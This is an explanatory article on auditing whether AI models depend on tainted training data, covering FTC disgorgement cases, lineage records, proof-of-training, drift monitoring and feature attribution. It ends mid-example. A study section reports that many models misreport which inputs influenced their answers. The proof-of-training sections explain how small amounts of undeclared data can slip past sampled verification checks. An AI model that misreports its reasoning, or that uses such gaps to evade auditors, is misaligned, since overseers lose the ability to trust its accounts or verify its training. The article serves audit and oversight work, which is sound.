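# Using model explanation and monitoring tools to find out whether an AI system depends on tainted training data

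## What an audit for tainted training data has to establish

A machine-learning model that recognises faces, scores loan applications or writes text gets most of its behaviour from the examples in its training dataset. *Tainted data* is material that should not have been included in that dataset, such as photographs that a company shared in breach of its own privacy policy, documents whose use a contract or court order prohibited, or records that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. An audit tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on tainted data, and which parts of the model, or of the products around it, depend on that data.

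Nearly all the tools auditors use to look for tainted training data come from other fields. Monitoring software comes from engineers who keep models running, explanation methods come from people studying why a model made a particular decision, such as denying a loan, and tests for whether a model was trained on a given record come from privacy research. These tools measure different things, so a result that answers one question about tainted data often doesn't help answer another.

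### The OkCupid photographs

In March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought and settled a case over data of this kind. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the chief executive of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, e-mailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site's owner gave Clarifai nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic and location data, without a formal agreement or any limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this transfer.

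Clarifai later deleted the photos, but the settlement did not require it to. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, disclose and delete personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. It contains no deletion clause and requires no payment. Clarifai is not a party to the order, which refers to it only as a "third-party facial recognition technology company".

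Clarifai acted outside that order. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April, the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

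Neither Reuters nor The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) mentions any test of Clarifai's remaining models. Clarifai may have run one and kept it private, but the public record contains only the company's word. The most important gap, which The Next Web points out, is that nobody outside the company knows whether the deleted models survive elsewhere, through licensing or in other models derived from them. More than eleven years passed between the transfer and the deletion, which is ample time for a company to build new models from old ones.

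### Orders to destroy models

*Model disgorgement*, or algorithmic disgorgement, means removing tainted data together with its effects on a model, at the extreme by destroying the model. The name comes from an older remedy in which a court makes a wrongdoer give up ill-gotten money. The argument for extending it to models is that a company has less incentive to follow the rules if it has to delete only the raw files and can keep the product it built from them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the remedy made one company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes this phrase alongside a similar argument from Chopra's colleague Rebecca Slaughter.

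The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested personal data through a Facebook app. The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to destroy the data and anything, including algorithms and equations, that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. The company had ten days to do so and then had to confirm it in a sworn statement. It may have had no one left to comply, since it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the case, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC issues opinion and order against Cambridge Analytica*.

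Everalbum was a working business that ran a photo-storage app named Ever and developed facial recognition from its users' pictures. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy, within ninety days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* confirms that the final order of May 2021 kept this wording. The clause covers pictures from all the app's users, including those who had no complaint. The required proof of compliance was again a sworn statement, and the order does not require a test of any model that the company kept.

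"In whole or in part" is a test of origin, with no threshold. Read literally, it covers a model trained on ten million photographs if just one was barred, even if no measurement could tell the model from one trained without that photograph. The technology blog Pixel Envy asked in *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* how a company can remove unlawfully acquired pictures from a trained model. Under the Everalbum order it does not have to, because it must delete the whole model. The difficulty is then deciding which models count, and the privacy lawyer Ben Winters told CyberScoop that companies would probably end up with an "overinclusive set of data and of algorithms" to delete. A company with poor records cannot safely argue for a shorter list.

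American regulators have since become less keen on deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) contrasts this with the years under the previous chair, Lina Khan, when deletion was a common term in privacy settlements. Meador added that all options remained open, and *IAPP Global Summit 2026* (Duball, 2026) reports that he was speaking personally and described a policy of case-by-case enforcement without advance rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directs the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo those that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency has already set aside one order on that ground, against the maker of a writing tool, according to *A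 Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). That order concerned fake reviews, not training data. Deletion is still legally available as a remedy in the United States, but a company that expects the current FTC to demand it is probably being pessimistic.

European law leaves more room for degree. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators of the EU, dealt with models built on unlawfully processed personal data in its Opinion 28/2024, after the Irish regulator had asked for guidance. Slides from the EDPB (2025) sort the cases by who operates the model and by whether personal data remains inside it:

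- If the company that broke the law also deploys the model, and the model retains personal data, the original breach may make the deployment unlawful too. The regulator decides case by case.
- If a different company deploys such a model, the Opinion looks at whether that company made a proper check of how the developer had built it.
- If someone has properly anonymised the model before deployment, the original breach no longer taints its later use, though regulators can still act against the development itself.

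Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) lists penalties ranging from a fine to erasure of the whole dataset or the model. It notes that the heaviest penalties depend on proportionality, including whether the company could retrain instead. Erasing only some people's data is also an option in principle, but *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* warns that this may be technically complex for a trained model.

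Under the Everalbum wording, an auditor only needs to prove that the data was used. Under the EDPB's Opinion, the legal result may change with how much of the data remains in the model and whether anyone can extract it. The second inquiry is much harder and requires defining what it means for a model to depend on data.

### Dependence as a comparison with a model that does not exist

Training starts with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. A small image classifier has a few million of them, and a large language model has many billions. The training procedure runs a batch of examples through the program, measures how far the answers are from the right ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further batches for thousands or millions of rounds. Each photograph shifts a great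 many parameters by tiny amounts, and later photographs shift them again, so no parameter belongs to any one example and nobody can find a single picture in a trained model and take it out.

*Fine-tuning* adapts a finished model by training it further on a smaller dataset, usually for a much shorter time. The new model inherits what the earlier training left in the parameters, so an untainted fine-tuning set doesn't show that the original model is untainted. A company that has only fine-tuned other firms' models may therefore own tainted models without having handled any tainted data.

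Given the beginning of a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is its *log-probability*, which is about −0.7 for a token with a 50% chance and about −4.6 for one with a 1% chance. The sum of the log-probabilities of a document's tokens measures how predictable the document is to the model. Training tends to raise this sum for documents in the training set, and many statistical tests of whether a model was trained on a document check for that increase.

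*Data dependence* is the difference between the model as it is and the model that the same training would have produced without the data in question. Write D for the full training set, S for the tainted part and T for the training procedure, so that T(D) is the model the developer has. For any behaviour f that an auditor can measure, such as the error rate on a set of test photographs or the log-probability of a sentence,

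dependence of f on S = f(T(D)) − f(T(D without S)).

The second term is hard to measure because usually nobody has trained that model, and for a large system training it could cost many millions of dollars. Much of the technical literature on this subject is about estimating the second term without training the model.

Even an auditor who can afford to retrain the model without the tainted data has to compare the two versions carefully, because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models if they use different starting values or a different order of examples. Suppose a face matcher gets 97.0% of test pairs right, and a version retrained without the barred photographs gets 96.8%. If repeated runs on the same data vary by 0.3 points either way, that gap is not evidence that the model depends on the photographs. The auditor would have to train several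 models with the photographs and several without, then compare the two groups.

Copies cause a subtler error. Suppose the developer scraped the same barred archive from two websites. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same things from the other, but removing both may change a lot. An auditor who tests the copies one at a time will correctly report that the model doesn't depend on either one, but the two reports together will mislead readers about whether it depends on the archive. S therefore has to include every copy the auditor can find.

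It also has to include anything derived from the tainted data. Developers often use one model's outputs as training labels for the next, so a dataset may contain innocent-looking files that exist only because of tainted photographs. If those files are left in place, the comparison understates the dependence.

Data dependence measures how the tainted data affected a particular model, but it is a poor measure of the commercial advantage the company got from taking the data. This limit bears on Chopra's argument about fruits. The definition holds everything but the tainted data fixed, whereas a real company without OkCupid's photographs might have licensed others and ended up with an equally good model, later and at greater expense.

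### Four questions

People who ask whether a model "contains" tainted data may have any of these in mind:

1. Did the developer train on the data?
2. Which of the model's outputs does the data affect?
3. Which components carry the effect?
4. After an attempt at removal, is the effect gone?

Use refers to what someone did with the data, whether or not it measurably affected the model. A few hundred documents in a dataset of billions may have no detectable effect on the model's behavior, so finding no effect doesn't show that the documents weren't used. The opposite error, inferring use from the model's behavior, is just as common. A language model that completes a paragraph from a barred book word for word may have learned it from lawful web pages, since hundreds of them may quote a famous paragraph. Similarly, a facial-recognition model that identifies an OkCupid user may have learned that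 face from a licensed news photograph.

How much a model's outputs depend on tainted data usually varies across its behaviours. Barred medical records might strongly affect a chatbot's replies about one rare disease but have no effect on its cooking advice. A finding that "the model depends on the data" is therefore incomplete unless the auditor states which behaviour was measured.

"Component" has two meanings in this work, and reports mix them. A product engineer may mean one of the several models in a product, such as the face detector, the matcher or the age estimator. Records of *data lineage*, which show which datasets went into which models and which systems use those models, cover components in this sense. A researcher who studies the internals of neural networks may mean particular layers or groups of parameters within a single model. Someone deciding what to switch off needs the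 first meaning, while someone hoping to remove the tainted data's effect and keep the model needs the second, and also needs to know that the removal worked.

It is easiest to read too much into a negative result on that last point. A model can stop producing the barred text when a tester asks for it, yet retain enough in its parameters to produce it again after a little more training. Suppressing an effect therefore looks the same from outside as removing it. By the definition above, removal should make the repaired model indistinguishable, on the behaviours that matter, from one that never had the data. Destroying the model meets that standard for that model, but does not remove the data's influence from a second model already fine-tuned from it.

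Clarifai's statement referred to deleting "any models trained on the data". To do that, the company had to determine which models had used the photographs, presumably from its own records. The phrase may or may not cover models that learned from the photographs indirectly, through inherited parameters or labels.

### What the auditor can get at

How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends mostly on access.

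| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and study the answers; look for reproduced text | Affected outputs in part; use, if the model reproduces something distinctive enough |
| Log-probabilities | Compare suspect documents with similar ones that the developer cannot have used | Use, with a measurable error rate; a finer check on removal |
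| Weights | Inspect the model's inner workings, switch parts off, train it further | Components inside the model; whether a removed effect comes back |
| Training data and logs | Search the data, follow the records, retrain without the suspect part if the budget allows | Use, directly; with the weights as well, all four |

The kinds of access in these rows do not strictly build on one another. An auditor who has only a published model's weights can compute every log-probability, but has no list of training files and must still infer use from statistics. An inspector given access to a company's training archive but not the model could establish use within an afternoon, but would learn nothing about effects. Some commercial services return log-probabilities for only a handful of likely tokens, or for none, which leaves an outside tester with the access described in the top row.

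The bottom row also depends on trust. Logs contain what the company recorded, and an auditor has to check that they belong to the model in question and that nobody has deleted entries. The OkCupid case illustrates why these checks matter. The FTC's complaint accuses the site and its parent's companies of trying for years to conceal the transfer, and the FTC had to go to federal court to enforce its demand for information.

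Regulators have stronger means than journalists or customers. The Cambridge Analytica order gave the FTC access to the firm's computer equipment and electronic files, including passwords, for copying. Everalbum had to produce records within ten days of a written request. An agency with technical staff could use these powers to obtain weights and training sets, though neither order mentions testing a model. The OkCupid settlement requires only OkCupid and Match to produce records, so the FTC would need Clarifai's cooperation or a new legal demand to examine Clarifai's models.

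### Explanation and monitoring platforms

Many companies that run models already own software for monitoring and explaining them, but it mainly handles what goes into a deployed model and what comes out. It can help show where training data came from only if someone has also connected it to the records of how the developer trained the model. Companies gained a new reason to ask where their data had gone in March 2022, when Kate Kaye of the news site Protocol reported that forced deletion of algorithms could become routine for the FTC. Fiddler AI is a typical vendor of monitoring and explanation software. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation that evaluated such tools with two Stanford professors, describes Fiddler's platform as offering business and statistical metrics, performance monitoring and model explanations. In slides for the company, Kenthapadi (2022) pairs each group of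 users with a question, such as "Are these decisions fair?" for auditors and regulators, and how to monitor and debug a model for IT staff. The same slides quote a chief data scientist who lost $500,000 to one weekend of *drift*, a change over time in a deployed model's inputs or outputs relative to a reference period. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) observes that engineers often design explanation methods for other engineers, who use them to find and fix faults, and that even data scientists disagree about how to read the results.

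## Tracing the data through lineage and monitoring records

An auditor who has a company's training records may be able to show that the company used a tainted dataset just by looking it up. But the records are often incomplete, and the company under investigation wrote them.

### How a lineage graph works

Lineage software stores its records as a graph. Each node is a dataset, a training run (one execution of the training program), a model version or a deployed service, and each arrow leads from an ingredient to its product. The simplest graph in *Querying Lineage Entities*, a page of the manual for Amazon's SageMaker platform, goes from a dataset to a training job, a model and finally an endpoint, which is a running service that answers requests. A regulator investigating a barred dataset searches for its *descendants*, which are everything downstream of it and may carry its effects. A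 customer worried about one service searches for its *ascendants*, which are everything upstream of it.

Tools differ mainly in how much they leave to the programmer. SageMaker adds nodes for jobs, models and endpoints automatically, although AWS's *Introduction to entities* adds the condition "if the data is available". In Weights & Biases, a commercial tool for tracking experiments, the programmer writes one line of code to mark a dataset as the input of a run and another to mark the model as its output, as the company's *Explore artifact lineage graphs* explains. If either line is missing, the lineage graph will lack the corresponding arrow.

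The open-source tool MLflow stores a dataset's name and source, a label for its purpose such as "training", and a *digest*, a short string computed from the contents. The digest changes with the contents, not the name, so an auditor can in principle use it to recognise a renamed dataset.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how companies often combine such tools, using DVC, a version-control tool for large files, to identify the exact bytes of every input and MLflow to track the training. Thorough records are feasible for large models too. NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration* describes a pipeline for its Nemotron language models that links every data transformation and saved model back to the raw data. Such records are easy to keep during training but very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

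### A worked example

Suppose a company holds a dataset called "profile photos" that it has no right to use. It trains a face matcher on these photos, and an age estimator on the same photos mixed with licensed portraits. Later it fine-tunes the face matcher on lawful passport pictures to make a door-entry model. A fourth model, which tags landscapes, was built without any of these datasets or models.

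| Model | Made from | Service that runs it | Flag the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matcher | Profile photos | Account login | Yes |
| Age estimator | Profile photos, licensed portraits | Age check | Yes |
| Door-entry model | Face matcher, passport pictures | Office gates | Yes |
| Landscape tagger | Licensed landscapes | Photo album | No |

A search for the descendants of "profile photos" returns three models and three services, but a search for runs that list "profile photos" among their inputs returns only two models. The second search misses the door-entry model, whose own training set is entirely lawful.

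The lineage graph therefore connects the door-entry model to the tainted data only if it includes the link from the face matcher to the fine-tuning run. MLflow can record this link, since a run can log models as well as datasets as its inputs, according to Databricks' *Log Inputs*. But if an engineer logs only the passport pictures, the door-entry model will look clean. For every run with no starting model on record, an auditor should check the training code, which normally names the weights file that the run loaded.

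A lineage search can miss services that depend on the tainted data or flag services that don't. AWS limits its searches to a depth of 10. Each generation of fine-tuning adds two links to the chain, a run and a model, so a service that runs a fifth-generation model is eleven links from the original dataset, one beyond the limit. A second search from the last model found can reach it. Google Cloud allows up to 100 levels. SageMaker can also search upstream and downstream at once, which produces false alarms. AWS gives the example of two services that appear together because their models share a software image, though the services may not share any data.

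A flag on the office gates in the lineage graph shows only that their model descends from the photos. That is enough under an order worded like Everalbum's. If the legal result depends on what remains in the model, the auditor can use the graph only to choose which models to test.

### What breaks the trace

The most common gap in these records is a training run that nobody logged. An engineer may train a model on a laptop or in a trial account, or the company may have adopted lineage software too late to record the run. Snowflake's *ML Lineage* states that only objects created after a customer switches the feature on carry lineage, and customers have to link models trained elsewhere by hand. Databricks' *Data lineage* does not display lineage collected more than a year ago. Google Cloud lets administrators turn off recording for particular services to save money. OkCupid's photographs changed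 hands in 2014, long before most companies kept records like these, so finding no record of data that old would be very weak evidence that a model didn't use it.

Lineage is also coarse. Meta's lineage system covers graphs with billions of nodes but deliberately leaves out anything smaller than a dataset, according to *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026). If someone copies three million barred photos into a folder of fifty million, the graph will show at most an arrow from one folder to the other. Google Cloud's *Data lineage considerations for Knowledge Catalog* notes that such systems record the movement of data, not the data itself, so an auditor can't search the graph for a particular photo.

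Matching digests do not prove that two datasets are identical. For datasets in the format of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, MLflow computes the digest from only the first 10,000 rows, so two datasets that differ only after that point get the same digest. The programmer can also supply a digest by hand. When a company registers a dataset without loading it, MLflow computes the digest from the dataset's name, source and column layout, not its contents. The auditor should at least compare row counts and file sizes, and preferably recompute the digest over the whole file.

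Models obtained from other developers carry the effects of their earlier training, but usually come without full records of it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) estimated the missing entries in the records of published language models. Once the records were complete, seven patterns of reuse became the later parts of longer chains, which began with an earlier fine-tuning or a merger of several models. The filled-in entries are estimates, but they suggest that a model whose record lists one fine-tuning step often has older ancestors. Even where a link to another organisation exists, Google Cloud leaves the details of that organisation's node blank. The auditor of a fine-tuned model then has to question the original developer, who may have no obligation to reply.

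Synthetic data can hide a dataset's tainted origin without anyone intending it. Suppose the tainted face matcher labels a million lawful street photos and the company trains a new model on the labels. AWS can list processing jobs that used a given endpoint, so the link is recoverable if the labelling ran as a job on the platform. If an engineer instead called the service from a script and saved the answers to a file, the lineage graph shows the file as a new source with no link to the face matcher. Auditors should ask where both the labels and the photos came from.

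A company under investigation may also be able to delete lineage records or leave things out of them. Google Cloud users cannot alter a lineage event, but they can delete it. Weights & Biases keeps a dated history of who added model versions to a collection or removed them, which makes undisclosed removals easier to spot, but a company doesn't have to put a model in a collection at all. Nobody outside Clarifai can check any records behind its statement for such gaps. A careful auditor compares lineage records with evidence that is harder to alter, such as a cloud provider's bills, and asks about any month with a large bill for computing time but no logged training runs.

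### Proving what data a training run used

Some researchers want to check the training itself instead of trusting the company's records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes *proof of training data*, a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript that includes the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The outsider then checks the transcript for signs of forgery.

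- **Retraining a segment.** The outsider loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer lists next, and sees whether the result lands close to the next checkpoint. It will not match exactly, because hardware adds small random differences. This is the most reliable check, and too expensive to run on more than a few segments.
- **Looking for fresh memorisation.** A model predicts examples it has just seen unusually well. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this as M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d), where *loss* is the size of the prediction error. M jumps at the checkpoint right after the model trains on d, then fades. Invented checkpoints lack the jump.
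- **Fixing the order in advance.** The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the dataset, a hash being a digest that nobody can feasibly forge. Changing a single bit of the data scrambles the whole order, so a developer cannot easily construct an innocent-looking dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.

The memorisation and ordering checks together take about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training when the outsider samples one example in a hundred. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, they detected transcripts spliced from two training runs and transcripts with made-up checkpoints.

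These checks are poor at detecting when a developer has trained on undeclared data as well as the declared data, which is the deception that matters most here. An outside verifier cannot test whether the model has memorised documents that the developer never mentioned. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared computer code to one training segment, the weights changed suspiciously much and retraining confirmed the problem, but a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. They say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

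An auditor who already holds the suspect documents can run the memorisation check on them directly. Memorisation is strongest just after the model sees a document, so saved checkpoints are better evidence than the finished model. She should ask for them early, before a routine clean-up deletes them.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address undeclared data by monitoring training as it happens. Their software keeps a signed, append-only log. For every update to the weights, it stores a hash of the batch of examples and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared batch produces the declared change. With 1% of updates replayed, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with two billion parameters. An outsider can then ask whether a given example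 was in the training data.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that poisoning attacks need. Smaller amounts are harder to detect. If the software replays each update with probability 1%, the chance of catching at least one of k improper updates is roughly 1 − 0.99^k. The chance is about 95% for 300 improper updates but only 5% for five. A developer who slipped one barred book into five batches would probably pass the check, even though an order covering models developed "in whole or in part" from the book would apply. Replaying more updates makes detection more likely but takes more computation.

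The scheme also has to resist tampering on a computer that the developer controls. Its fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program, and Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge or modify this program. Since a hash matches only exact text, a clean result for one version of a document does not rule out a lightly edited copy.

Cryptography offers stronger guarantees but requires more computation. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show an outsider that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that fix the data and weights in advance with a cryptographic commitment, prove that each training update was computed correctly, and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Liu and Sharma say such methods are usually too slow to be practical,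 citing one that takes just under a second per update for a model with only ten million parameters.

Auditors should also check what a certificate covers, because "proof of training" has more than one meaning. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the value that a fixed set of weights achieves on chosen evaluation texts, which does not reveal what the developer trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible and proofs to establish which batches the run used. Someone still has to decide whether the eligible data was lawful, since the hash of a photograph contains no information about consent. A proof that covers only the fine-tuning also leaves the original model unexamined.

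All these schemes require the developer to save checkpoints, fix the data order or run extra software during training. They could make future cases like OkCupid's much easier to investigate, but they come too late for models that already exist.

### What monitoring platforms compute

To measure drift, a monitoring platform sorts a model's recent inputs or outputs into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in the reference period or dataset. A widely used measure of the difference is the *population stability index* (PSI). With p for the share of recent cases in a bin and q for the share of reference cases,

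PSI = sum over bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q).

Suppose half of an age-check service's users were under thirty in the reference month, and this month 60% are. The younger bin contributes (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.018, and the older bin contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04. Both terms are positive because p − q and the logarithm always have the same sign, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 is a small change.

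The example code in MLflow's documentation uses a simpler method, comparing the mean and standard deviation of each numeric column with those of a reference dataset. Some platforms also monitor feature attributions, the scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

The PSI formula does not include the model's training data. Two age estimators serving the same users this month would have identical input drift, even if only one was trained on barred photos, because input drift depends only on who the users are. Output drift does depend on the model, but it compares the model's recent answers with its earlier ones. If a model was tainted from its first day, its reference period is tainted too, and it will show no drift if its users stay the same. A lawful model will drift when the company launches a student discount that brings in younger users.

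The reference dataset may still be worth requesting. In Fiddler's explanation tool, the customer specifies this dataset when importing the model, and it could be a sample of the training data. If so, the monitoring platform may hold a copy of files that the company has deleted elsewhere.

### What monitoring can add to an audit

Monitoring becomes more useful after a company says it has removed the tainted data. The auditor can take logged inputs, run them through the old and new versions of the model, and compare the answers. If the inputs differ, a change in customers looks like a change in the model. The answers also need to be compared case by case, because totals can hide changes. Suppose a face matcher accepts 500 of 1,000 pairs both before and after retraining, but 40 pairs have gone from match to non-match and 40 the other way. The population stability index (PSI) of the outputs is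 zero although 80 answers have changed.

Even 80 changed answers may fall within the ordinary variation between training runs, and a company can get a similar result just by blocking certain outputs. Finding out whether the data's effect is gone requires other methods.

Logs also show when a model was used. The production example in MLflow's documentation stores the date, the model version and the number of cases for each batch of predictions. Records like these could settle the questions about Clarifai's models that Reuters could not get answered. Investigators can also use them to check a sworn statement that a model version was deleted, because a record of that version being used the following week is hard to explain away.

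These logs are perhaps most useful for checking the lineage graph. A model version that was used to serve customers but has no recorded training run is evidence of a gap in the graph, and the auditor can ask about that specific version.

### Documents that a system consults at run time

Many AI products search a collection of documents when a user asks a question and paste the passages they find into the model's input. A barred document in that collection may never have been training data. Deleting it from the collection stops the system from retrieving it, without changing the model's weights. Some architectures try to extend this kind of separation to training data. Barred passages can still become training data if the company later fine-tunes a model on saved conversations that contain them.

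Good logs record which passages the system retrieved for each answer. Seekr, a vendor of explanation tools, offers to trace a retrieved passage to its file, page and lines, and separately to identify which sources influenced each statement in an answer. These two functions are easy to confuse, but a system may retrieve a barred medical article and then give an answer the model would have given without it.

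The direct way to find out whether a model used an article is to ask the question again without it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues used this check in an experiment published in October 2026, *Did the Model Use That?* They gave models questions together with outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. When a model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked again four times. They counted the information as influential if the answer came back at most once and non-influential if it came back three or four times, and they excluded cases where it came back twice. They also counted information as non-influential if the model had not followed it.

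They then tested whether models report this influence correctly when asked to end each answer with a line naming what they relied on. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model names influential information and how often it leaves out the rest. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine of them named influential suggestions only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the non-influential ones, so its statements gave little information about which suggestions had influenced it.

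Zhou and colleagues used a method they call CREDIT to train four smaller open models to do better. They had each model answer questions, used the removal check to find what had influenced each answer, corrected only the final line, and then fine-tuned the model on its own corrected responses. Balanced accuracy on users' suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A model trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, which shows that the gain came from the corrected labels rather than from practice in writing the line. Another model had learned to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, which scored 0.74, but its final answers also stayed at 0.50. This result probably matters to companies that rely on a model's visible reasoning for this purpose.

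The skill carried over unevenly to other kinds of information. On long passages arguing for a wrong answer, which resemble retrieved documents more than short suggestions do, one model's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three training runs. It barely improved on notes placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Training on users' suggestions alone made it worse at crediting search tools and other outside sources. When the prompt contained two conflicting sources, three CREDIT models scored between 0.75 and 0.79, and two of them credited another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where that answer had been decisive.

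These error rates are too high for an auditor to rely on the model's own statement about a disputed document. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, one of the open models, was wrong in 339 of 2,121 scored cases across several kinds of information. The questions also had short answers that are easy to compare, whereas a chatbot's reply may run to several pages and draw on a document for one sentence. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may misread a statement that the model relied on nothing, and they recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

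That check takes little compute for a retrieved document because it requires no retraining. As with duplicated training data, though, the auditor has to remove every copy at once, including any retrieved news story that repeats the barred article's main finding.

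## What feature attribution shows, and why it does not identify training data

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. The reasoning is similar to asking a model the same question without a retrieved article to see whether the article changed the answer. Commercial explanation platforms mainly produce these scores, so an investigator who asks a company to explain its model will probably receive them. The scores describe how the finished model treats one input, and that input usually doesn't contain the tainted training data.

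### How platforms compute the scores

Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%, compared with 20% for a typical applicant. An attribution method divides the ten-point difference among the fields on the application form, perhaps +9 for existing debts, +4 for a short employment history and −3 for a good income. With text, the method divides the difference among words, and with images, among pixels or regions.

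The simplest methods that Fiddler offers replace one field at a time with zero, or with its average, and record how much the prediction changes. This gives misleading scores when fields interact. For example, a model that multiplies two numbers, a and b, predicts 2 for the input (2, 1). Setting either number to zero reduces the prediction to zero, so each gets a score of 2, and the scores add up to 4, twice the prediction.

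The *Shapley value* avoids this double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players, and here each field is a player. The calculation starts from a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for an ordinary or neutral case. It switches the fields one by one to their real values and records how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order of switching, it averages over every possible order. Write v(C) for the prediction when only the fields in group C have their real values, |C| for the number of fields in that group, and n for the number of fields in total. Then

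score of field j = sum over all groups C without j of [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C plus j) − v(C)].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in C come before j. In the multiplication example with a baseline of (0, 0), whichever number comes second gets credit for the whole 2, so each gets an average credit of 1 over the two orders.

Twenty fields can be combined into about a million groups, and each group needs its own prediction. Fiddler therefore uses only a sample of the groups, and so does Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends the sampled version for models such as combinations of decision trees and neural networks.

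For neural networks alone, both companies offer *integrated gradients*. A gradient is a slope, the rate at which the prediction changes as one field changes. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline r to the input x and averages the slopes along the way:

score of field j = (x_j − r_j) × ∫₀¹ [slope of f with respect to field j, at the point r + t(x − r)] dt.

Here f is the prediction as a function of the input, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a picture with a black baseline, increasing t gradually brightens the picture from black. Google's third method, XRAI, adds up such scores over small regions of an image and ranks the regions.

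In the multiplication example, integrated gradients also gives 1 and 1. If the model computes a²b instead, the Shapley values are 2 and 2, but integrated gradients gives about 2.7 and 1.3. An auditor can estimate Shapley values from predictions alone, but needs the slopes, and so in practice the weights, to compute integrated gradients.

### The baseline

Both methods satisfy *completeness*, which means the scores add up to f(x) − f(r), the prediction for the input x minus the prediction for the baseline r. A score therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen r. Google Cloud lets the customer choose it, and suggests the median ride for a model that predicts how long bike rides will last. In Fiddler, the baseline prediction is usually close to the average prediction over the customer's reference dataset.

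The choice of baseline can change the scores. If f = 3a + b and the input is (a, b) = (2, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives a a score of 6 and b a score of 1, while a baseline of (1, 1) gives them 3 and 0. The model uses b the same way in both cases, but b's score falls to zero because the input and the second baseline have the same value of b.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that scores are meaningful only relative to assumptions like these, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An audit report that quotes scores should at least name the method and the baseline, because nobody can reproduce the scores without them.

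### Two training sets with identical scores

A very small model shows why attribution scores cannot identify training data. A company fits a weighted sum of two input numbers, with no constant term, to either a licensed dataset or a barred one, each containing two examples. An auditor wants to know which dataset the company used.

| | Licensed set | Barred set |
|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 0) → 3 | (2, 0) → 6 |
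| Second example | (0, 1) → 1 | (0, 3) → 3 |
| Fitted model | 3a + b | 3a + b |
| Scores at (2, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |

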